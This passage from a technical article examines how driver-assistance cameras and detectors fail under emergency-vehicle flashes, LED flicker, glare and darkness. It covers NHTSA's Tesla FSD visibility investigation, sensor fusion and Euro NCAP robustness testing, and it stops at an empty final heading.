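In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary emergency lamps can make a detector miss a car. The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, put lamps on parked cars. They filmed the cars with seven driver-assistance cameras, including the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and five dashcams, and ran four common detectors on the recordings. They could not test Tesla's own detection software because they had no access to it.

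With the lamps off, the detectors recognised the car in the Tesla recording with confidence steadily above 0.9. With the lamps on, the confidence of three of them fluctuated, sometimes falling below 0.4. In one pair of images, a detector called SSD had a confidence of 0.98 with the lamps off and 0.03 with them on.

The swings in confidence matched the lamp's flashing. In another recording, the frequency spectrum of all four detectors' confidence had a peak at about 1.3 cycles a second, the same frequency that a light sensor measured from the same type of lamp. The peak disappeared when the lamp was off, which is strong evidence that the lamp caused the swings. Stray light from each flash spreads over the car and changes its colours in the image, which probably makes it look less like the cars in the training data.

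Feldman and colleagues filmed a car from five metres as daylight faded, with its emergency lights on and off. Detection confidence stayed high in the dark with the lights off, and in good light with them on. It became unstable only when the lights flashed in the dark. Even then, the lowest score from one detector, Faster R-CNN, was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in the brightest light. A system using that detector and accepting scores above 0.5 would have detected the car in every image.

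Whether a detector misses the car depends on the model, the confidence threshold and the lamp. In tests of 14 flash patterns from two lamp sets, Faster R-CNN was little affected by the blue set, but about 20% of its scores fell below 0.4 with the red and blue set. Colour probably doesn't explain the difference, since detection was similarly unstable with blue, yellow and red lamps in a separate test. The sets may have differed in brightness or timing.

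Feldman and colleagues tried three trackers, which are programs that link detections from one image to the next, and none compensated for the losses. One flash cycle lasts about 0.77 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 23 metres. If the braking software waits for several detections in a row, each dip could also restart the count.

All the distance tests took place within 30 metres. Detection was best at 10 metres and worse at 3 and 30. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car at 110 km/h needs about 74 metres to stop, so the tests don't cover the distances at which it would have to recognise a parked fire engine to stop in time.

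The study identifies a plausible cause of the Tesla crashes but does not establish it. "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles," Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, told WIRED in an article that Ben-Gurion University reposted as *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*. In the same article, a spokesperson for the regulator confirmed that some driver-assistance systems had not responded properly when emergency lights were flashing ahead.

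### Training on artificial flashes

Feldman and colleagues tried removing the stray light before detection, using four existing flare-removal methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. This lowered Faster R-CNN's average confidence from 0.63 to 0.59 or less. Three of the methods also took more than 40 milliseconds per image, longer than the 33 milliseconds between images at 30 frames per second.

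Caracetamol, the researchers' own remedy, uses a network based on CycleGAN to remove the flashes, then runs a retrained copy of the detector on the result. It also runs the original detector on the unaltered image and combines both sets of detections so that no original detection is lost.

The retraining needed artificial flashes because BDD100K, despite its many night images, lacks emergency vehicles with their lamps on at night. A short script added blurred red or blue light at a random place in about 27,500 of its night images. These are the results on the YouTube videos:

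| Detector | Average confidence, original | Retrained | Retrained, flashes removed | Share of scores above 0.5, original | Share above 0.5, retrained and flashes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 51% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 71% | 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 47% | 56% |

For Faster R-CNN, retraining produced almost all of the gain, which suggests that the car was still recognisable and the detector had lacked training examples. YOLOv3 needed both steps, and SSD improved little. Flashes added by the script also worked better than more elaborate ones generated by CycleGAN, just as simple edits often worked better in the day-to-night experiments.

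Higher confidence does not necessarily mean better detection, however, because the results do not report false positives, and a detector that had become more confident about everything would also look better. The share of YOLOv3's scores above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so a system that required 0.8 would detect these vehicles less often than before. The timings of 26 to 37 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card cover flash removal and one detector, but the full system runs two detectors.

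### Why a traffic light can look dark by day

An LED has almost no afterglow, so its light follows the current. Electronics usually dim it by switching it on and off rapidly, a method called pulse-width modulation. *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) explains that designers must keep the frequency above 90 Hz (90 pulses a second) so that people see a steady light. Above 90 Hz, they can choose almost any frequency and pulse length, and they rarely consider cameras.

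A lamp pulsed at 90 Hz and lit 10% of the time has a cycle of 11.1 milliseconds, of which it is dark for 10. A camera with a 1-millisecond exposure misses the pulse entirely if the exposure starts in the first 9 milliseconds of the dark period. The chance of that is 9 / 11.1, or 81%. In general,

share of exposures that miss the lamp = 1 − D − f·t

where D is the share of time the lamp is lit, f is its frequency and t is the exposure time in seconds. If the result is negative, every exposure catches some light. Because cameras use short exposures in bright light, this failure is most likely by day, when emergency flashes disturb detectors least.

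Checking several images in a row may not help. At 30 images a second, a 90 Hz lamp completes exactly three cycles between images, so each exposure falls at the same point in the cycle and the lamp appears dark in every image or in none. At 90.1 Hz, that point drifts and the pattern repeats every ten seconds, and the lamp appears dark for about eight of them. A car at 50 km/h would travel more than 110 metres in those eight seconds.

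Wittpahl and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a flickering headlamp could be mistaken for a turn signal. They calculate that a lamp pulsed at 180.5 Hz appears to brighten and fade every two seconds when filmed at 30 images per second. A 181 Hz lamp would appear to flash once a second, which is even more like a turn signal.

### Longer exposures and what they cost

An exposure of about 11 milliseconds always catches part of a pulse from a lamp at 90 Hz or more, but by day it collects too much light. The pixel in the earlier example reached its capacity of 10,000 electrons in one millisecond under an overcast sky, so it would receive 110,000 in eleven. The long exposure also blurs moving objects. A paper by Iida, Kawamata and colleagues (2023) on an automotive sensor with pixels of two sizes includes a long-exposure image of a moving car with an unreadable number plate.

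Combining a long exposure with a short one avoids the saturation, but the short one can miss the pulse again. Automotive sensors therefore need a way to make one long exposure without saturating. *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation* (Oh, Velichko and colleagues, 2020) describes a sensor in which each pixel has a capacitor that stores the excess electrons. In simulations, the sensor detected every lamp whose cycle was shorter than the 16.6-millisecond exposure. For the brightest lamps, it still needed a second exposure of 0.13 milliseconds, and the recorded brightness then varied greatly from image to image, so such a lamp would stay visible but seem to flicker. The capacitor design also adds noise when the sensor is hot, which the engineers had to reduce by changing the manufacturing process.

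Iida and colleagues at Sony instead put a dark grey filter over some of the pixels, which makes them a twentieth as sensitive as unfiltered ones. The filtered pixels can collect light for 11 milliseconds without saturating on an LED signal seen against the sky. Because of the filter, a quarter of the sensor's small pixels contribute little in the dark. The sensor also has no blue filter because the engineers judged blue less important for driving, although many police lamps are blue.

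None of these sensors can average out emergency flashes, because the lamp stays dark between flashes for far longer than any single exposure. A longer exposure may even make the problem worse. When Feldman and colleagues lengthened a phone camera's exposure from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second, the detector's confidence became less stable. Raising the camera's gain made it more stable. Both changes brighten the image, so overexposure alone can't easily explain why they had opposite effects. An engineer who lengthens exposures to record traffic lights should therefore test the camera with emergency lamps too.

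### What a test set would need

A still image can't show that a lamp is flashing. If a detector misses a police car in one labelled image, that image can't show that the miss will recur with every flash. BDD100K's main detection labels cover only one image per clip, although a much smaller tracking set has boxes throughout each clip. nuScenes has labels for two images a second, but tracking a lamp that flashes 1.3 times a second requires more than 2.6 labelled images a second. Average recall also doesn't show the order of the misses. A detector that misses a car in 60 of 300 images might miss it for one image at a time or for two seconds without a break.

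Simulators with steady lamps leave out both emergency flashes and LED flicker. To reproduce LED flicker, a simulator must add up the lamp's changing light over each exposure instead of drawing a single instant. Emergency flashes would be easier to add with Liu and colleagues' method, which renders each group of lamps separately. A developer could give the emergency lamps their own image and change its weight from frame to frame.

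A useful test set for emergency lamps would contain video at the camera's full frame rate, recorded from moving cars at distances from a few metres to more than 200. Each scene would need a matching recording with the lamps off, because detections fluctuate for other reasons too. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating, and what can we do* (2022) reports noticeable fluctuations even with motionless objects, flicker-free light and no video compression. The score should include the longest unbroken run of misses and the number of false positives.

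LED flicker needs a different set of tests. Imatest (2020), a maker of camera-testing software, lists what to vary: the lamp's brightness, frequency, pulse shape and the share of each cycle it is lit, along with the camera's exposure scheme. It suggests filming a bank of lamps that pulse at staggered times, so that one recording covers many points in the cycle. Short clips are risky because a one-second clip of the 90.1 Hz lamp could contain only dark images or no dark images at all. Sumner's *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal* presents a way to calculate how much video a test needs.

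The number of combinations is too large to test with physical lamps and cameras, so Wittpahl and colleagues simulate them. They also evaluate measures proposed by an IEEE working group on automotive image quality. One of these, the flicker detection index, is the probability that a lamp stands out from its background by a set amount. For the 90 Hz lamp and 1-millisecond exposures, it would be at most 0.19. Wittpahl and colleagues found a flaw in another measure, which checks whether the recorded brightness is close to the expected value. The expected value was the brightness of a lamp that is always on, which a pulsed lamp can't reach even when the camera records it perfectly.

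## Detecting that the camera cannot see: the Tesla investigation

Low sun or thick fog can hide the road from any camera, however good the sensor and training data. A driver-assistance system therefore needs *degradation detection*, a function that recognises when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warns the driver or limits the system. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has been investigating since 2024 whether this function fails in Teslas.

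### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. It steers and controls speed on city streets and highways, but the driver must supervise it. It relies on cameras alone. Teslas also used radar until mid-2021, when the company began to drop it and released a software update that detects when the cameras' view is degraded.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimates that the investigation covers about 2.4 million cars.

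NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed this stage of the investigation in March 2026. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD either did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In the additional crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

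The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and started work on an update to the degradation detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that the other six would have happened much as they did. Even for those three, "affected" could mean an earlier warning followed by the same collision.

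The count of nine may be too low, because Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. By October 2025, the agency was auditing Tesla's crash reporting because many reports had arrived several months or more after the crash, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

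The case is now an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. In the opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA questions both the original and updated degradation detectors and adds six recent incidents for analysis. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel would decide whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

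### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In several of them, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how long FSD then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has after the alert before the system switches itself off.

At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres per second. Suppose the software needs one second to recognise glare and half a second to sound an alert, and the driver needs two seconds to look up and brake. The car covers 97 metres before it begins to slow and another 48 while braking at 8 m/s². A hazard hidden in the glare must be at least 145 metres away when the glare appears, or the warning comes too late to prevent a crash.

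In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made the change and requested any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to notice the message and respond.

NHTSA has also asked Tesla for a technical description of "direct photon counting" and for its view on whether the feature would have helped in each crash. Tesla presented the feature in an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

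The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed picture. If so, raw counts could help in some glare, but not when the glare fills the sensor's pixels. Suppose, as a rough example, that each pixel can hold 10,000 electrons, and glare adds 9,000 to every pixel on and around a car ahead. The car contributes 400 and the road behind it 500. The difference of 100 is about equal to the noise in one pixel (√9,450, or 97), but over 100 pixels it stands out clearly. A processed image with 256 even levels would reduce the difference to two or three levels, which compression might erase. If the glare adds 10,000 electrons instead, every pixel is full, so the car and the road give the same reading and no processing can separate them. A claim to have eliminated the problem would need evidence from scenes where glare fills the pixels.

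The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to design changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and asked for the tests and internal messages behind it. The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the document's title. The document could equally record a proposal that Tesla tested and rejected.

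Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight requests, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The answers on warning times, the yellow alert and the detector's error counts were still due in August. As of early December 2026, no reply from Tesla appears to be public, and there is no sign that a recall has been issued or the investigation closed.

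Tesla may have sent a reply that the public cannot read, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that when NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about another product, the Cybercab, the public version of the answer contained no information.

### How far the case applies to night

NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions "that the vehicle cannot clear", and it notes in a footnote to the July letter that headlights may clear darkness. NHTSA's request for detection distances lists clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare, but not night. The investigation is therefore mainly about glare, fog and dust.

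However, low beams reach only about 50 metres, so a car travelling at 100 km/h on an unlit road cannot stop within the distance they light. Driving in fog poses the same problem. It is reasonable to ask whether a degradation detector should warn the driver about this, but NHTSA has not asked that in this investigation.

The case also does not prove a gap in the training data. Glare, fog and dust can remove an object from the image altogether, and better training would then help little. NHTSA has asked for the original video of each crash, which could help show whether this happened. The network should have been able to detect the vehicle ahead if a person can see it in the video. If nobody can, the camera failed, and so did the degradation detector, which gave no warning.

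That detector could have a training gap of its own. NHTSA asked about two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and requested the size of each version's training set and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. A detector trained on thousands of images of fog and only a few of dust might well miss dust, though so far this is only a possibility.

Even if Tesla answered NHTSA's questions in full, the size of the risk would remain uncertain. NHTSA requested the monthly mileage driven with FSD and in other modes, but not a breakdown by visibility. Nobody could use those figures to calculate FSD's crash rate per mile driven in sun glare, or to compare it with the rate for human drivers in the same conditions.

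### How software can recognise a poor image

The simplest degradation detectors measure the image. Software can count saturated pixels to detect glare, or measure contrast to detect fog. In even fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls with distance d:

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast without fog, and β describes how thick the fog is. If β is 0.03 per metre, an object keeps 22% of its contrast at 50 metres, 5% at 100 metres, and a little over 1% at 145 metres, the distance in the earlier example. A car could use this relationship to estimate how far it can see and slow down accordingly.

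An average over the whole image can miss a small patch of glare that hides a car. In a 1,600 × 900 image with a 70-degree horizontal view, a car 60 metres ahead covers about 34 by 29 pixels, which is less than 0.1% of the image. Glare over that area could leave the average almost unchanged. At night, limits set on daytime images would cause repeated false alarms, because ordinary night images are dark and have large areas without contrast. Loosening the limits to prevent them may also suppress real warnings.

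A second approach relies on the network's own *uncertainty*. For each object or pixel, a classifier spreads its confidence over the classes, and entropy measures how evenly:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With two classes, an even split gives an entropy of 1, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.08. Developers can also train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This takes more computing time and works only partly. On BDD100K's night images, confidence stayed unreliable even when several networks were combined.

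*Tests for unfamiliar input* ask whether an image resembles the training images at all. One common version takes the network's internal features f for the new image and measures how far they lie from the training average μ, allowing for the normal spread Σ:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For a single feature with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an image with a value of 0.9 is four standard deviations from the mean, and the software could raise an alarm. But unfamiliar images are often harmless, such as those showing a new kind of advertising screen, and the test can miss dangerous conditions that are common in the training set. If a developer adds many images of low sun to that set, low sun becomes familiar and the test stops flagging it, even though the sun still hides whatever is in front of it.

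### Why a confident network may give no warning

An object detector gives a confidence score for each box it draws. If fog hides a vehicle completely, the detector draws no box, so there is no low score for other software to detect. The output looks the same as for an empty road. The detector that Zhang, Han and colleagues tested failed mainly by missing objects.

Segmentation networks must label every pixel, so they can't fail silently in this way, but they can be confidently wrong. Networks usually turn their internal scores z into confidences with the softmax function:

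pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The function only compares the classes with one another. If "road" scores 8 and "vehicle" scores 0, the network's confidence in "road" is 99.97%, whether the score of 8 came from visible asphalt or from a grey blur where road usually appears. In ACDC's night images, as described earlier, a network's confidence did not identify the areas that were too dark to judge.

Comparing detections over time can catch some of these failures. A vehicle that FSD has followed for several seconds should not vanish without turning off or pulling away, so a sudden loss is a reason to suspect the camera. This check might have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, but not in those where it never detected one. For those, the software could check whether it still detects things that should be there, such as lane markings at the car's stopping distance.

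### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm leaves the driver unaware that the cameras cannot see. Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) describes two missed alarms in Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a parked Tesla with a phone. Both cars crashed in snowy car parks after the software failed to detect snow covering their forward cameras. Tesla released updates in January 2025 to detect blocked cameras.

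Developers could avoid most missed alarms by making the detector more sensitive, but poor visibility is rare, so false alarms soon swamp the real ones. The following numbers are invented. Divide about 278 hours of driving into 100,000 stretches of ten seconds, and suppose that visibility is dangerously poor in 100 of them:

| Setting | Poor stretches detected | Good stretches that trigger an alarm | Real alarms | Missed | False alarms |
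|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 5 | 999 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.05% | 70 | 30 | 50 |

With the sensitive setting, a driver would get three to four false alarms an hour, and fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Most drivers would soon ignore the alarms. The strict setting would give a false alarm every five or six hours, but would miss six times as many dangerous stretches.

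NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off. It wants to know which updates since April 2023 aimed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the braking they caused, and whether those updates made the system miss more cases of poor visibility. Too many false alarms might also explain why Tesla made the alert yellow and silent, since a quieter alert annoys drivers less, but the company's reasons are not public. Drivers can also overlook a quieter alert more easily when visibility really is poor.

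Tesla has had reason to worry about false alarms in braking. In 2022, NHTSA had 758 reports of Model 3 and Model Y cars braking unexpectedly (NHTSA, 2022). The agency closed its inquiry into 695,000 cars on the day it sent the July letter, citing the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The reports are not evidence about the degradation detector, but complaints of this kind push a developer towards stricter settings.

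Counts of right and wrong alarms also don't measure timing. An alarm half a second before impact counts as correct but comes too late to be useful, so a detector could have an excellent score and still fail in every crash NHTSA has examined.

### Whether more sensors add safety or confusion

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in an August 2025 post that Electrek (2025) reprinted. Musk was less absolute in private messages that Electrek published, writing that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed and ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

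Companies that use lidar disagree. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that lidar will see what is ahead where a camera is "completely blinded" (Fortune, 2025). An executive at Waymo, whose robotaxis carry cameras, lidar and radar, told Mathews (2025) in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* that lidar and radar are important to safety "under all conditions". Waymo's chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, makes a more careful argument in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He considers cameras alone reasonable for matching human drivers or for building an assistance product, but expects safety to stop improving too early for a car meant to be far better than a person. FSD as sold to owners is an assistance product, so Tesla and Waymo are closer on this point than their public quarrel suggests.

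All of these people are defending a design their company has chosen or favours. Farley's claim holds better for some conditions than for others. Darkness hardly affects lidar, and glare affects it much less than a camera, but fog and dust scatter its laser pulses. Radar passes through fog and dust easily but gives a coarser picture. Between them, the crashes NHTSA is investigating involve all of these conditions, so it isn't clear that any single extra sensor would have prevented them all.

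Musk's question does have an answer in statistics. Suppose a camera and a lidar each estimate the distance to a vehicle, with independent errors whose standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂. The best combination gives the camera the weight

w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

and the rest to the lidar. The result is then more accurate than either sensor alone. If both have an error of 1 metre, they get equal weight and the combined error is 0.7 metres. Now let glare raise the camera's error to 10 metres. If the software keeps averaging the two equally, the combined error becomes 5 metres, five times worse than using the lidar alone. If it knows how bad the camera has become, it cuts the camera's weight to 1% and keeps the error just under 1 metre. So disagreement between sensors does harm a car that can't tell which one to trust, and the remedy is degradation detection. A camera-only car needs that too.

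For a yes-or-no decision such as braking, the rule for combining sensors matters even more. If a camera misses 40% of vehicles in glare and a radar independently misses 10%, a car that brakes when either sensor detects something misses 4%. Requiring both to agree raises that to 46%, more than with either sensor alone, though the car will rarely brake unnecessarily. The Uber car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, but hit a pedestrian whom its radar had detected more than five seconds earlier.

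### Camera and lidar at night: UP-Fuse

*UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a degraded camera worsens the performance of a system that also has lidar. The system must assign a class to every lidar point and separate individual objects such as cars. The score, *panoptic quality*, combines how many objects and surfaces a method recognises with how accurately it outlines them.

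UP-Fuse includes a small network that estimates how far to trust each part of the camera image. To train it, the researchers altered images, for example by changing their brightness or blanking out a camera, and measured how much the internal features changed:

d = |F_original − F_altered|

The small network learns to predict d from the altered features alone, since no clean copy is available on the road. UP-Fuse converts the prediction to an uncertainty between 0 and 1,

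U = 1 − e^(−d)

and multiplies the camera features by 1 − U before adding them to the lidar features. With d at 0.1, the camera features keep 90% of their strength. At 3, they keep 5%, and the method relies almost entirely on lidar.

For the night test, Mohan and colleagues trained four methods on 630 daytime scenes from nuScenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. They also trained a version of each without the camera. The last column comes from a separate experiment on the ordinary validation set, in which the methods had trained with cameras failing at random and then lost all camera input during the test:

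| Method | Lidar only, night | Lidar and camera, night | Change at night | Change when the cameras fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 63.1 | 60.0 | −3.1 | −5.0 |
| LCPS | 63.3 | 60.6 | −2.7 | −4.2 |
| IAL | 65.6 | 63.5 | −2.1 | −4.6 |
| UP-Fuse | 64.2 | 64.3 | +0.1 | −1.2 |

Adding a camera lowered the night scores of three of the four methods, so Musk is right that a second sensor can lower performance. But here the harmful sensor was the camera, and ignoring it would have been better. The fourth method, UP-Fuse, gained 0.1 points, which is too little to matter in practice. IAL with lidar alone had the best night score in the table. In ordinary conditions, cameras raised the scores of all four methods by 3.7 to 6.4 points in the camera-failure experiment, so leaving them out altogether would lower performance substantially.

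The nuScenes night test is small, with five minutes of driving in 20-second scenes. It has no buses, construction vehicles, trailers or traffic cones, which leaves about a dozen classes. A 25-point drop in one class would be enough to produce IAL's whole 2.1-point loss.

One of the alterations used to train UP-Fuse's uncertainty network shifts an image's colours to match those of other datasets, including Dark Zurich, which has thousands of night photographs. If the researchers kept that step for the night test, UP-Fuse had already learned how night colours affect its features, and part of its advantage may come from that training rather than from how it weighs the sensors. Running the test again without Dark Zurich would show how much of the advantage comes from the night images.

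The uncertainty estimate works best when a camera goes blank, which is the most obvious failure. Its correlation with the actual change in the features was 0.96 in that case, but 0.73 in artificial fog and 0.69 for changes in brightness. A correlation of 0.69 accounts for about half of the variation, so the method will sometimes give too much weight to a dim image or discard a usable one.

Darkness is also the easiest case for this design, because lidar works as well at night as by day. In fog or dust both sensors would deteriorate, and UP-Fuse estimates uncertainty only for the camera. A Tesla has no lidar to fall back on, so even with a perfect estimate of the camera's uncertainty, FSD could only slow down or warn the driver in time.

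## Darkness in vehicle safety tests: Euro NCAP and the US braking rule

A track test, like a dataset, covers a selected set of conditions. Testers choose the dummy, its clothes, the speeds and the light, and repeat a few combinations so they can compare cars fairly. Carmakers know these choices in advance and can tune a car to them, so the score may overstate how well the car brakes for people who look or move differently. The Honda CR-V, for example, had a good night rating from IIHS but did not slow for a dummy in reflective strips.

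Euro NCAP, which awards new cars in Europe their safety stars, has changed its tests for this reason. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues warn that systems optimised for narrow tests can score highly and still perform worse under small, realistic variations. In early trials with four cars, some systems that had done well in the standard test responded much more weakly after changes as minor as placing a few traffic cones along the car's path.

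### How Euro NCAP tests in the dark

Under the protocol in force since January 2026, standard tests account for about 80% of the score for avoiding frontal collisions. Another 10% comes from harder versions of these tests, with higher speeds or less overlap between the car and its target. The last 10% comes from *robustness layers*, which each change one feature of a standard test, such as the target's speed or the lighting.

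Pedestrians already appear in the standard night tests. MathWorks, whose software simulates the protocol, lists four pedestrian scenarios that run both by day and at night. The robustness layers extend darkness to other road users and add glare:

| Lighting layer | Where it applies | Main evidence | Track test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, at 1 lux | Scenarios that otherwise run only by day; the target has realistic lights | Maker's field data | If Euro NCAP requests one |
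| Low sun | All daytime scenarios | Maker's field data | No |
| Headlamp glare | Standard night scenarios | Maker's field data | If Euro NCAP requests one |

Euro NCAP has a stricter check for layers that vary the target's movement than for light. The maker predicts how the car will perform, and Euro NCAP picks one layer at random for each scenario and tests it on the track. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails that layer. For light, Euro NCAP relies mainly on what the maker submits.

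Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes the track set-up for headlamp glare. A stationary car faces the test vehicle from the next lane with its low beams on, 1.5 to 2.5 metres behind the dummy's path. In one version, the dummy crosses from the far side of the road, so it passes in front of the headlamps. This is a useful test of lens flare, but the conditions are easier than on many country roads because the street lamps are on and the other car neither moves nor uses high beams.

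The standard night tests with a crossing pedestrian also use street lamps. The 1 lux layer applies only to scenarios without a standard night test, so it does not add a test of a pedestrian crossing an unlit road. This gap is important because US crash data showed no benefit from pedestrian AEB on unlit roads.

### What the maker has to submit

In Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), carmakers tick the road users their system can detect under each layer and supply at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each claim. A carmaker that claims every lighting condition would have to submit at least 15 clips for night, 15 for low sun and 3 for headlamp glare, a minimum that totals less than three minutes of video. The carmaker also declares that the car's braking strategy does not change in these conditions.

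The maker chooses the clips, so they show that the system can detect a cyclist at night but not how often it does. A maker could supply three good clips even if its system missed nine cyclists in ten.

The template also has fields for the detection rate, classification accuracy, false braking rate and share of driving done at night. It does not split the detection rate by day and night, so the average can look good even when detection at night is poor. It also lists the system's training data as a possible source of evidence, but a detection rate measured on images the network has learned from will usually be too high.

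Euro NCAP sets no pass mark for these figures and accepts other evidence where a maker considers them commercially sensitive. Its stated aim is to judge whether the maker made reasonable efforts to validate the system. Performance may get worse in the dark, as long as the function stays available and the maker can explain the loss. This leniency has practical reasons. Testers cannot schedule low sun, and two laboratories must be able to get the same result.

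The scoring also gives carmakers little incentive to perform well at night. The 13 robustness layers together make up a tenth of the frontal-collision score, so if they counted equally, the night layer would be worth less than 1% of that score. Palao and colleagues expect the programme to move towards testing wider ranges of conditions from 2029, with more simulation and real-world tests.

### How one production camera coped with darkness

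In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how the new layers affect a car's sensors. Most of the team work for IDIADA, a Spanish vehicle-testing company, and one works for Euro NCAP. They fitted a saloon with a single camera behind the windscreen and a long-range radar in the grille, both of the kind carmakers install. The camera came with its own detection software, so its results describe the camera and software together.

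Robots drove the saloon towards another car or a car-shaped target, while satellite positioning recorded the true distance to within 2 centimetres. At each distance up to 150 metres, the researchers calculated three things:

- the detection rate, meaning the share of the sensor's readings that included the target
- the error in the target's position
- the error in its speed

Darkness affected the camera more than any other test condition. The camera detected the target much less often in the dark, and it misjudged the target's distance and speed along the road. The radar was stable. The camera also detected the target less often beyond 100 metres when the target was turned at an angle. In most tests with a car crossing from the side, neither sensor detected it early enough for a useful comparison.

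Some of the lost detections may be errors in distance. Perez and colleagues discarded any detection that was off by both more than 5 metres and more than 15% of the true distance. If the camera detected a car 100 metres away but placed it at 120 metres, they counted a miss. Such errors are plausible at night, because a single-camera system often estimates distance from the point where a car's wheels touch the road, and that point may be dark. It would help to know how many misses were of this kind, because a system with radar can correct a wrong distance more easily than it can identify an object the camera never detected.

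The study tested only one camera and one radar, and used only cars as targets, so it does not show how the camera would handle pedestrians, who carry no lamps.

### Whether tuning can make up for the camera

Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new demands by recalibrating the control logic, the software that decides when to brake. Recalibration is a one-off cost, whereas better sensors add to the price of every car. The conclusion is reasonable if each layer counts equally, because most of the layers they tested hardly affected the sensors, but it is much less convincing for darkness.

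A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 80 km/h needs 42 metres to stop under the braking assumptions used earlier. If it first detects the vehicle from 30 metres away, it crashes at about 50 km/h. Software that reacted in 0.3 seconds instead of 0.5 would lower the impact speed to about 40 km/h, but the car would still crash because it detected the vehicle too late.

Radar may solve this problem. If it detects the vehicle at 100 metres and the software brakes without camera confirmation, the car stops easily. That is a change in control logic, so Perez and colleagues may be right even about darkness when the obstacle is another car. However, braking on radar alone causes more false alarms from signs and bridges.

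Pedestrians are harder for radar to detect than cars because they return a much weaker echo. The only radar-only model among the eight small SUVs in the IIHS tests performed worst in daylight. Perez and colleagues expect the night layer to push carmakers and camera suppliers to improve their systems, which suggests they do not think tuning is enough there. Repeating the study with pedestrian dummies, and with a complete car before and after recalibration, would test the claim properly.

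### What the US rule requires

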